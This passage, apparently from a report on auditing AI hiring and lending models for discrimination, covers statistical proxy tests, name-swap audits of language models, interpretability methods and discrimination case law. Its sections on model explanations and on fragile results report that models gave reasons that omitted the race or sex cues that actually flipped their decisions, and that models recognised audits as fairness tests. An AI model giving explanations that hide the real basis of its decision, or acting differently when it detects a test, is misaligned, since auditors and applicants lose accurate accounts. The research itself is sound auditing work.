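π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the Bayes factor, which here means how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it before the auditor calls the feature a proxy. The pattern appears in 20% of women's CVs and 5% of men's, so its own Bayes factor is 4. If the auditor sets B at 4, then T is (4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.8. Women make up exactly 0.8 of the people with the pattern, so it just counts as a proxy.

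The formula adjusts for the size of the group. If an auditor instead required a 95% share for every group, a value would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reveal membership of a group that made up half the applicants, but about 614 for a group that made up 3%, so small minorities would almost never have a proxy. With B fixed at 4, the required share for the 3% group falls to about 11%.

Sharma tried the distributional test on artificial data in which the group made up 20% of the population. The test detected two features that were only weakly correlated with membership. The first had a rare value, present in 1% of records, and about 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group. Its correlation with membership was 0.19 and its mutual information was 0.014. The second had a narrow band of values in which 91% of people were members, and its correlation was 0.02.

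The test's weak point is the choice of B. If the auditor sets it at 19, the threshold in the hiring example rises to 0.95 and the pattern no longer counts as a proxy, even though the applicants are the same. Sharma uses 19 in one demonstration and 3 in another, and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. Small samples also complicate the test. Sharma advises comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval, which for 250 CVs is about 0.76, so a cautious auditor would clear the pattern at a B of 4 and catch it at 3. Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The arithmetic is still sound, but an organisation that chooses its own B can largely determine the result, so an auditor should fix B before seeing the data and report the Bayes factor itself.

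The test also examines one feature at a time, so it misses proxies that combine several. To catch these, the auditor can train a second model to predict sex from all the features together. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the employer, so that it can find the same kinds of combination. A search through thousands of combinations will find some that correlate with sex by chance, so the auditor should confirm each finding on CVs not used in the search.

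American institutions have tested for discrimination in lending for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that testing methods still vary widely. According to Sharma's account of those interviews, some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.

### Changing the input

The pattern could reveal an applicant's sex without affecting anyone's score. To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor neutralises the pattern in the 250 CVs that have it, changes nothing else, and runs all 2,000 CVs through the model again with the same cut-off. This time 360 women (36%) and 465 men (46.5%) pass, so the gap in selection rates falls from 15 points to 10.5. The pattern therefore accounts for 4.5 points, or 30% of the original gap.

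Sixty more of the 200 women with career gaps pass, as do 15 more of the 50 men. That is 30% of each group, so the model was penalising men and women with career gaps equally. Women lost more overall because four times as many of them had gaps.

With the cut-off unchanged, 825 people now pass instead of 750. If the employer can interview only 750, it will have to raise the cut-off, and some people who passed the first time will fail. An auditor should report results for both cut-offs, since the unchanged one isolates the effect of the pattern and the raised one is closer to what would happen in practice.

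The remaining gap of 10.5 points is too large to put down to chance, and the impact ratio is still only 0.77. Part of the gap may come from other proxies, such as phrases that men use more often, which the auditor can test in the same way. Part may come from the certificate that fewer of the women hold. The auditor can compare women and men who both have it, then women and men who both lack it. If the gap nearly vanishes in both comparisons, the certificate probably explains most of it, and the employer knows what it has to justify. The editing may also have left traces, since a CV with its employment gaps closed can still show slower promotion.

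*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) offers a formal way to divide such a gap. The researchers generated 60,800 CVs from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses were related much as they are in real life. They split the effect of a protected characteristic on a model's score into one part that runs through qualifications and another that runs through proxies. The total effect can hide both parts, because an advantage in one can cancel a disadvantage in the other.

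The difficulty is deciding which features belong on which path. Yu and colleagues count education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies, but acknowledge that this is only one plausible division. Under it, Duke Power's diploma rule would have counted as permissible, and so would much of the penalty for career gaps, because a gap reduces years of experience. The method can measure each path, but a court still has to decide whether the feature suits the job.

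Neutralising a feature can also be difficult. If the auditor turns a two-year gap into two years of full-time work, the edit adds experience as well as removing the gap, and the score may rise for either reason. If the auditor deletes the dates instead, the CV may look like nothing in the training data, and the model's score may be unreliable. Some edits are easy, and Weerts and colleagues think an auditor could readily detect a model that marks down CVs containing the word "women's", as Amazon's tool did according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). Writing style is much harder to neutralise, because nobody can say exactly what a woman's CV would look like if a man had written it.

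### Removing a feature and retraining

Retraining instead shows what the model would have learned without the feature. The auditor deletes employment dates and working hours from the training data, trains a new model and counts who passes.

If the retrained model still has a 15-point gap, the original model may never have relied on the pattern, or the new one may be using substitutes for it, such as total years of experience or the seniority of the last job. Wording can also be a substitute. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025) describes written language as the richest source of clues to gender in a CV. In the invented case, neutralising the pattern let 60 more women pass, so the original model did rely on it, and a retrained model with the same gap must be using something else in its place.

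An employer relying on Title VII's causation defence may point to such a retrained model. The claimant's expert should respond by changing the career gaps in the inputs to the model the employer actually used.

It is better to delete related features as a group, because they can substitute for each other. The auditor should also retrain a few times without deleting anything, because randomness in training alone may move the gap by a point or two.

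Removing a proxy does not always make a model much less accurate. When Sharma took education out of a model that predicted Californians' incomes, its accuracy score fell only from 0.896 to 0.887.

### Paired applications and name swaps

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in one signal and compares the results. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A model is easier to test than an employer, because the auditor can submit thousands of fictitious applications without deceiving a recruiter.

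Only the pairs that receive different decisions tell the auditor anything. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, the usual statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of Black and white names through each of 14 language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer.

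The best-known audit of this kind, which Kim and Eisler cite, is *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 CVs for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work history, education and skills at random from real distributions. They gave each CV a name that suggested a race and sex, then asked GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100. The CVs were not strictly paired, but the groups' qualifications should be similar on average in such a large random sample.

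| Compared with white men | Average score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35% of all the CVs reached 80. Overall, the scores of Black and white candidates differed by only 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men. An auditor who tested race and sex separately would have missed most of the penalty on Black men. The researchers later repeated the exercise with four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that every model favoured women and most penalised Black men.

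Other audits have produced conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, the opposite of what An and colleagues found, although one team asked the model for a yes or no and the other for a score. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. University of Washington researchers reported that three models ranking CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time.

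Results also go out of date. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, every model released since 2024 either slightly favoured Black candidates or showed no clear gap, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight advantages for women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers try to correct such biases. A study of GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence for a claimant challenging a hiring tool bought in 2026.

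### What a clean name swap leaves out

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage showed a gap that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Such a result would have little bearing on the invented case, though an employer might offer it as a defence. If the employer there removed applicants' names, a name swap would change nothing, and the model would still penalise career gaps. A name swap shows whether a model reacts to a name, but indirect discrimination usually works through other information in the CV. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that recent models have become less biased about explicit gender and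 race but remain significantly biased about educational background.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how much a test that only swaps names can miss. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping work history, education and skills the same, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The men's versions had a male name, title and pronouns and words such as "decisive". The women's had female equivalents and words such as "empathetic". Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. The researchers then tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns in 300 of the CVs, using four models in two recruiting roles. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable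 effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

The wording came from lists that a language model wrote and no human raters checked, so it may be more stereotyped than the wording in real CVs. But a model that reacts to wording in this way could pass a name-swap test and still put women at a disadvantage.

Paired tests can also fail because a model doesn't detect the signal or because it recognises the test. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' backgrounds, the models identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.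 They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so a tie may show only that the texts were otherwise the same. Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the test by varying the quality of the applications.

Their study also shows how easily an auditor can create a false result. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by at least as much as the largest racial difference they measured. When they reworded their instructions, the models seemed to mark Black candidates down by 0.32 points, but the researchers then realised that the two groups had been attached to different applications. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

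### Who chooses the test data

All these tests depend on which CVs the auditor uses, and the vendor often chooses them. A vendor that tests its model on recent graduates will find few career gaps, and so little sign of the pattern. Its report may be accurate for graduates but useless to an employer hiring people in their forties. Weerts and colleagues warn that a feature can be a proxy in one population but not in another.

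*Mobley* has made vendors' tests harder to check. Swisher notes that the court left open whether the plaintiffs could still obtain the data underlying Workday's privileged bias tests, but law firms already advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing. An employer can avoid the problem by running the tests itself, if its vendor contract allows it.

If only the vendor's results are available, the best question is how small a disparity its test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to their data. Their test measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero. A vendor that finds no disparity and hasn't done this check can't tell whether its model is fair or its test is too weak.

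## Looking for proxies inside neural networks

An auditor can edit CVs and compare scores without knowing how a model works. If the model is a neural network and the auditor has a copy, the auditor can also examine the calculation that turns a CV into a score. A neural network processes text in a series of steps, called layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, using weights fixed during training. The lists that the layers produce for a particular CV are called the network's activity, and researchers can read and alter them.

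Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with language models that screened CVs. They changed only the names and pronouns on real CVs of IT workers and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added a real company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women, usually by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text hardly changed the results.

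These preferences disadvantaged white and male candidates, whom the law also protects. Instructions had failed to remove the preferences, so Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of four open models, which brought every gap between groups below 2.5 percentage points.

### How a network stores a trait

Language models learn by predicting the next word. If a text says that someone attended a women's college, a network will be better at predicting "she" if it keeps track of the person's likely sex, so training encourages this tracking. Training has a similar effect on a screening model that learns from past callbacks if recruiters preferred men.

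The network has no slot labelled "sex". It spreads the trait over many numbers, which also carry other information. Imagine a tiny network that represents each CV with just two numbers. For women's CVs they average 4 and 2, and for men's they average 1 and 6. To get from the men's average to the women's, one adds 3 to the first number and subtracts 4 from the second. That step is a direction. Scaled to a length of 1, it becomes 0.6 and −0.8, and any CV has a position along it:

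position = 0.6 × (first number) − 0.8 × (second number)

The women's average is at 0.8 and the men's is at −4.2, so the midpoint is −1.7. A CV with the numbers 2 and 3 is at −1.2, slightly on the women's side, even if it doesn't state the applicant's sex. Real networks use thousands of numbers for each word, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Reading the trait with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that an auditor fits to a network's internal activity to predict a trait, such as sex. The auditor runs CVs from people of known sex through the network, records the activity at one layer, and finds the weighted sum of that activity that best separates women from men. The auditor then tries the formula on new CVs. If it is right much more often than chance, sex can be read from that layer.

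Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes on three open models to tell which of four ethnic groups a statement was about. The probes were correct about 75% of the time, which is not surprising because many of the statements named the group. They also used hospital notes that mentioned race only indirectly, for example through a patient's language or country of origin. In those notes, the direction for Black patients was associated with words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean".

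A successful probe demonstrates proxy capacity, meaning that the network has kept information about the applicant's sex. It does not demonstrate proxy use, because the score may not depend on that information. The probe also adds less than it may seem to, because the network's activity comes from the CV and cannot contain more information about sex than the CV does. Leininger and colleagues could already predict sex from the text of AI-written CVs.

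Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for competence by comparing a network's activity on sentences from self-described experts and novices. People's positions along it varied with their race, sex and income. Pushing the activity along this direction also affected hiring. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, normally accepted about 50% of candidates for an IT job, but accepted 75% when the researchers pushed one way and 25% when they pushed the other. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The study used only 111 underlying CVs, so it could have missed a small gap, but a lawyer who presented only the internal scores would mislead the court. The label "competence" is also doubtful for one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, which often gave rejected candidates higher positions than accepted ones.

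### Removing or strengthening the direction

To test whether the network uses a direction, the auditor has to change the activity and see whether the decision changes. Ablation does this by removing the direction's influence. In the two-number network, the auditor would move the CV along the direction from −1.2 to the halfway point of −1.7, which changes its numbers from 2 and 3 to 1.7 and 3.4. The network then finishes its calculation with the new numbers. Karvonen and Marks made the equivalent change for race and sex at every layer and every word.

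In their most useful experiment for proxy discrimination, the researchers removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A paired test alone could not show that race was the reason, because colleges also differ in prestige. But the gap shrank when the researchers removed a race direction derived from an unrelated set of made-up scenarios, so the college was probably acting as a proxy for race. This supports Judge Lin's view in *Mobley* that software could plausibly infer race from a Morehouse degree. However, it is not evidence about Workday's product, and a preference for Black colleges would have helped Mobley.

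Ablation had side effects. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the overall acceptance rate of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 54% to 67%, as well as changing the gap between groups.

Steering adds to a direction instead of removing it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) applied it to mortgage decisions. The study gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. When the researchers pushed the model's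 middle-layer activity for 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average, almost all became refusals. Pushing the activity for refused Black applicants towards the white average led to few approvals.

The researchers needed a very large push, which at full strength added 40 times the average difference between the two groups at that layer. Actually changing the name adds that difference about once, and it had no overall effect on approvals. Similarly, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports an experiment that copied the activity for "male" into a network writing an imaginary patient's history. The patient's sex did not change at normal strength, but always changed at double strength or more. Steering can show that a network is able to act on a trait, but an auditor must also report how strong a push it took.

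When Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group, the resulting directions changed far fewer decisions. But these directions were also much shorter, so adding them was a smaller intervention, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers suggest regulators could require vendors to show that adding a race or sex direction does not systematically alter outcomes. This requirement would go further than indirect discrimination law, because a model could fail the test while treating real applicants equally.

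### Feature dictionaries

Probes and steering require the auditor to choose a trait in advance, but a feature dictionary can suggest traits that nobody thought to test. To build one, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a list of thousands. They then label each entry based on the texts that activate it.

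In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied dictionaries to two Gemma 2 models processing hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The entry that best predicted whether a patient was Black scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, where 0.5 is chance. It responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When the researchers strengthened this entry and asked the models whether patients might become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the entry for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

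That association would be hard to find by editing notes one word at a time. But the dictionary was much less useful for removing bias. Deleting the Black entry reduced the share of Black patients in invented cocaine-abuse cases from 88% to 46%. In more realistic medical tasks, deleting all the race-related entries changed the models' leaning between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions about race worked better in four of the five tests, although instructions had failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment.

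The labels can also be wrong. One entry's published description linked it to vehicle repairs, but it responded to heart valve replacements in the hospital notes. A dictionary can also miss a trait. Tripathy and Buckmann found no entry for race in the mortgage model whose decisions they had reversed by steering. So a vendor can't show that its model ignores race just by searching a dictionary and finding no entry for it.

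### What the models' written reasons left out

An employer might give a rejected applicant a language model's own explanation of its decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same CV. Both explanations noted a military background and dated presentation, but the one for Williams described her skills as transferable, while the one for Baker expressed doubt that he was among the top applicants. The models that Ahsan and Wallace tested also left race out of their reasoning, even though the researchers made them state the patient's race at the start of the answer.

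In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for factors that influence models' decisions but often go unmentioned in their explanations. They used a language model to suggest features that might matter, then varied each one in hundreds or thousands of job, loan and university applications. They reported a feature only if it significantly changed decisions and the explanations cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Across seven models, the effects were about 2 to 6 percentage points. Three models favoured loan applicants who seemed more proficient in English, which could act as a proxy for ethnic origin. Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, though it sometimes added that the factor was irrelevant.

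Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's test with Meta's description, the racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues tested their prompts with and without a request for reasons. An auditor should at least use the employer's format.

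A language model's own account of its decision is therefore a poor basis for the explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet* requires. The absence of sex from that account is not evidence that sex played no part in the decision.

### Why the results are fragile

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the model's information about the trait. Later layers may rebuild it from hobbies, colleges or wording elsewhere in the CV, and a new probe may find it along another direction. Hu and colleagues identified individual units in the last four layers that were associated with each ethnic group, and reversed their effect. This changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

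Ablation can also remove too much. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested a small Gemma model that, unlike the models Karvonen and Marks studied, favoured white and Asian applicants. They looked for a race subspace, a set of directions rather than a single one, and replaced each applicant's position in it with the average. This reduced the differences between racial groups by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. But when they deleted the race subspace for hiring, the model rejected everyone, which eliminated the racial gap but made the model useless.

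The admissions subspace also worked on hiring decisions, where it reduced the differences by 63%. But it failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list. Averaging then cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. An expert who finds a race direction with one prompt can't assume it will work with the employer's prompt.

Results vary between models too. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, steering mainly reversed decisions about white applicants in Gemma-3 and about Black applicants in Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1, it produced incoherent answers instead of reliable reversals.

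Even the choice of which layer to measure can affect the conclusion. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In one open model, the researchers also measured how post-training had changed each trait's internal contribution to hiring. For disability, the change was negative at the last layer but slightly positive on average across all layers, so experts on opposing sides could each choose the figure that supported their case.

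### What such evidence could prove in a claim

The law never requires a claimant to look inside the network. She can name the whole model as the practice she is challenging. Internal evidence might still help in the United States if the employer insists that she isolate a feature. If removing one direction inside the network cancels the effect of both names and colleges, she can argue that the two features work together as a single practice, like the height and weight rules in *Dothard*.

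To prove disadvantage, a claimant needs figures on who passed, and a probe cannot replace them. Under *Essop*, a British claimant does not have to explain why pass rates differ. In Europe, a probe could contribute to a presumption of discrimination, as general research on face detection did for Robin Pocornie, but it would be weak evidence alone. Ablation is more useful for showing causation. If an American employer argues that its model did not cause the gap in pass rates, an expert could remove the model's sex direction and show that the gap narrows.

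Internal evidence may matter most when the employer tries to justify the model. If the edited model finds equally capable staff and passes more women, it may be a less discriminatory alternative, and the employer will struggle to explain why it needed the original. Giving the edited model a general knowledge test would not settle whether it is as good as the original, because the employer needs to know how well the people the model selects do the job.

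In the invented hiring case, fewer of the women may hold the certificate, so a direction derived from the average difference between women's and men's CVs may capture the certificate as well as sex. Removing that direction could hide a real qualification, and the employer could fairly object. The expert could instead derive the direction from women and men who all hold the certificate. Using pairs of CVs that differ only in the name would also exclude other differences in qualifications, but the resulting direction might miss differences in writing style.

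### What would make it reliable in court

None of the rulings on Deliveroo, Meta, Proctorio, State Farm or Workday relied on a network's internal activity. No tribunal elsewhere appears to have based a discrimination ruling on such evidence, although many lower-level decisions are never published.

American federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method behind it is unreliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether others can test the method, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists accept it. British and other European tribunals are generally freer to hear the evidence and decide how much weight to give it, but they would have similar reasons to doubt the method.

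The expert should repeat the test on new CVs, with the employer's actual prompt and the version of the model that rejected the applicant. Choosing the layer, direction and strength in advance would prevent a search for the most favourable result. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use feature dictionaries to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive pattern but drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and had made many choices during the analysis.

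To estimate an error rate, the expert needs cases with known answers. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. Their method caught 34 of the secret ones and correctly recognised that the model had stated all 40 open ones. The method uses only inputs and outputs, but an expert could test a probe or an ablation similarly, by training copies of a model with and without a known preference. The expert should also try random directions of the same length, to see how often they change as many decisions as the direction being tested.

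All of this requires access to the weights. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could edit only models whose weights were public. An employer that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have the weights, so a court would have to order the vendor to let an expert examine the model under confidentiality rules. The vendor must also have kept the version the employer used. Workday has already resisted smaller requests in *Mobley*, and a vendor would probably fight harder against a request to examine the model itself.

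## Deciding whether a proxy makes the discrimination direct

If a model relies on something that is inseparable from sex, the applicant may be able to claim direct discrimination instead. In EU and UK law, the employer would then largely lose the justification defence, except in age cases or where the job genuinely requires a person with the characteristic. Accurate prediction is not a defence. Sex helps insurers predict claims, but, as Weerts and colleagues note, the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that they could not use it to set premiums.

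To claim direct discrimination, the applicant would have to prove why the employer treated her worse, but she would not need figures for women as a group. British courts regard direct and indirect discrimination as mutually exclusive, so she can plead both but cannot win on both for the same treatment.

### Pregnancy and pension age

In 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee recommended her as the best candidate, but the centre refused to appoint her. Its insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefit because she was already pregnant when she applied, and the centre said it could not afford a replacement. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference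 that the centre's motive was financial or that all the other candidates were women.

The British equivalent is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. She got in free and he paid 75p. The Court of Appeal found no direct discrimination, because the council only wanted to help people on low incomes. The House of Lords disagreed by three to two, because the pension age depended on sex and Mr James would have got in free but for being a man. The council's good intentions were irrelevant.

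British judges have since required an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the characteristic. Weerts and colleagues explain that everyone who loses out under the criterion must have the characteristic, but not everyone with the characteristic has to lose out. Men over 65 swam free, but everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man.

The UK Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018), where a bakery refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The Court found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because people of any orientation can support gay marriage. A strong correlation between that opinion and being gay would not have changed the result.

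### Country of birth and electricity meters

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that country of birth alone is not inseparable from ethnic origin. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had applied for a car loan with his Danish-born partner. The lender, Jyske Finans, asked him for extra proof of identity under its anti-money-laundering rules because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. It did not ask his partner. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as language, religion and culture, and it would not presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

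The Court had taken a different approach two years earlier in *CHEZ*. The Bulgarian electricity supplier CHEZ had placed the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa on poles, six or seven metres above the ground, to prevent tampering. In other districts they were at about 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

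The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's inhabitants. The presence of other residents did not rule this out, and Nikolova could claim even though she was not Roma herself. The Court of Justice left the Bulgarian court to decide what the company's reasons were, but pointed to some of the evidence. CHEZ appeared to have used the high meters only in Roma districts. It blamed the tampering mainly on Roma people, and when asked for proof, said this was common knowledge. It also raised everyone's meter, whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

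If the Bulgarian court did not find that ethnic origin was the reason, the practice would be indirectly discriminatory and CHEZ could try to justify it. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims. But CHEZ would have to prove that tampering had happened in the district and was still a risk, and the Bulgarian court would have to consider less restrictive ways to prevent it. Even if no less restrictive way existed, the practice would be unlawful if it did too much harm to residents' interest in reading their meters and receiving electricity without being stigmatised.

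### Denmark's public housing law

In case C-417/23, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered a criterion in Denmark's public housing law that combined several neutral ones. A housing estate becomes a "transformation area" if, for five years, it has met at least two of four criteria concerning unemployment, crime, education and income, and more than half its residents have been "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries". The law then requires a plan to reduce the share of public family housing on the estate by 2030, which can mean ending tenants' leases (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Prohibition of discrimination*, 2025). Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen argued that this was ethnic discrimination.

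The Court first examined which criterion made the difference. An estate that met all four social criteria did not have to reduce its public housing if 50% or less of its residents were non-Western, but an estate above 50% had to after meeting only two. The share of non-Western residents therefore appeared decisive. This reasoning resembles an auditor's test of proxy use.

The Court then considered whether "non-Western" stood for ethnic origin. Following *Jyske Finans*, it treated a person's country of birth, and their parents' country of birth and nationality, as neutral when taken separately. But the Danish definition combined them, and the Court said that the combination could still be based on ethnic origin. This was so even though the definition covered many ethnic groups, because otherwise a government could avoid the Directive by treating several groups equally badly. The Court cited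 *Feryn* (2008), where it had found direct discrimination without identifying a particular ethnic group, after a company director said publicly that the firm would not hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people of foreign origin.

National judges could also look at the documents explaining why parliament had adopted the criterion. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had found direct discrimination. The Court left the decision to the Danish courts.

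Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on the same criterion in November 2026, in a separate case about 91 leases on an estate in Helsingør. It held that the criterion amounted to neither direct nor indirect discrimination (Højesteret, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet*, 2026). The judges considered the criterion neutral and found no evidence that the housing association had put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. The tenants' lawyer objected that the judges had looked more at the wording of the law than at how it worked in practice.

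The European judgment is useful to someone challenging a learned proxy, because models also combine features that reveal little separately. But the Danish parliament defined its combination openly and recorded its reasons in preparatory documents. A model has no such documents, although its developers may have written down why they kept or removed certain features. The Danish ruling also shows that a national court may find a combined criterion neutral, so claimants need evidence of group disadvantage in case the direct claim fails.

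### When a criterion is inseparable

A court can find direct discrimination either in the criterion itself or in the reason for using it. *Dekker* and *James* depended on the criterion, and the claimants did not have to prove hostility towards women or men. *CHEZ* depended mainly on the company's reasons, and in such cases the criterion can match the protected group quite loosely, as long as the protected characteristic determined the decision.

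When a claimant relies on the criterion itself, a high correlation isn't enough to show direct discrimination. The link came from biology in *Dekker* and from legislation in *James*, so collecting more data wouldn't have made it disappear in either case.

However, the Court of Justice does not always require exact correspondence. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on only conspicuous, large-sized signs of political, philosophical or religious belief can be direct discrimination, because some religions require such a sign, for example a headscarf. The ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. The Court has also treated reserving a benefit for married people as potential direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation where same-sex couples cannot marry. Unmarried heterosexual couples are also denied the benefit, but they can marry.

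Weerts and colleagues try to reconcile these cases by asking whether the criterion would still have applied to the claimant if she had not had the protected characteristic. A Muslim woman could say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion, and a gay couple could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation. Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between the criterion and the characteristic, and that a probabilistic relationship is a matter for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has stated this rule and that judges have decided these cases intuitively and sometimes inconsistently.

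### The case that some algorithms discriminate directly

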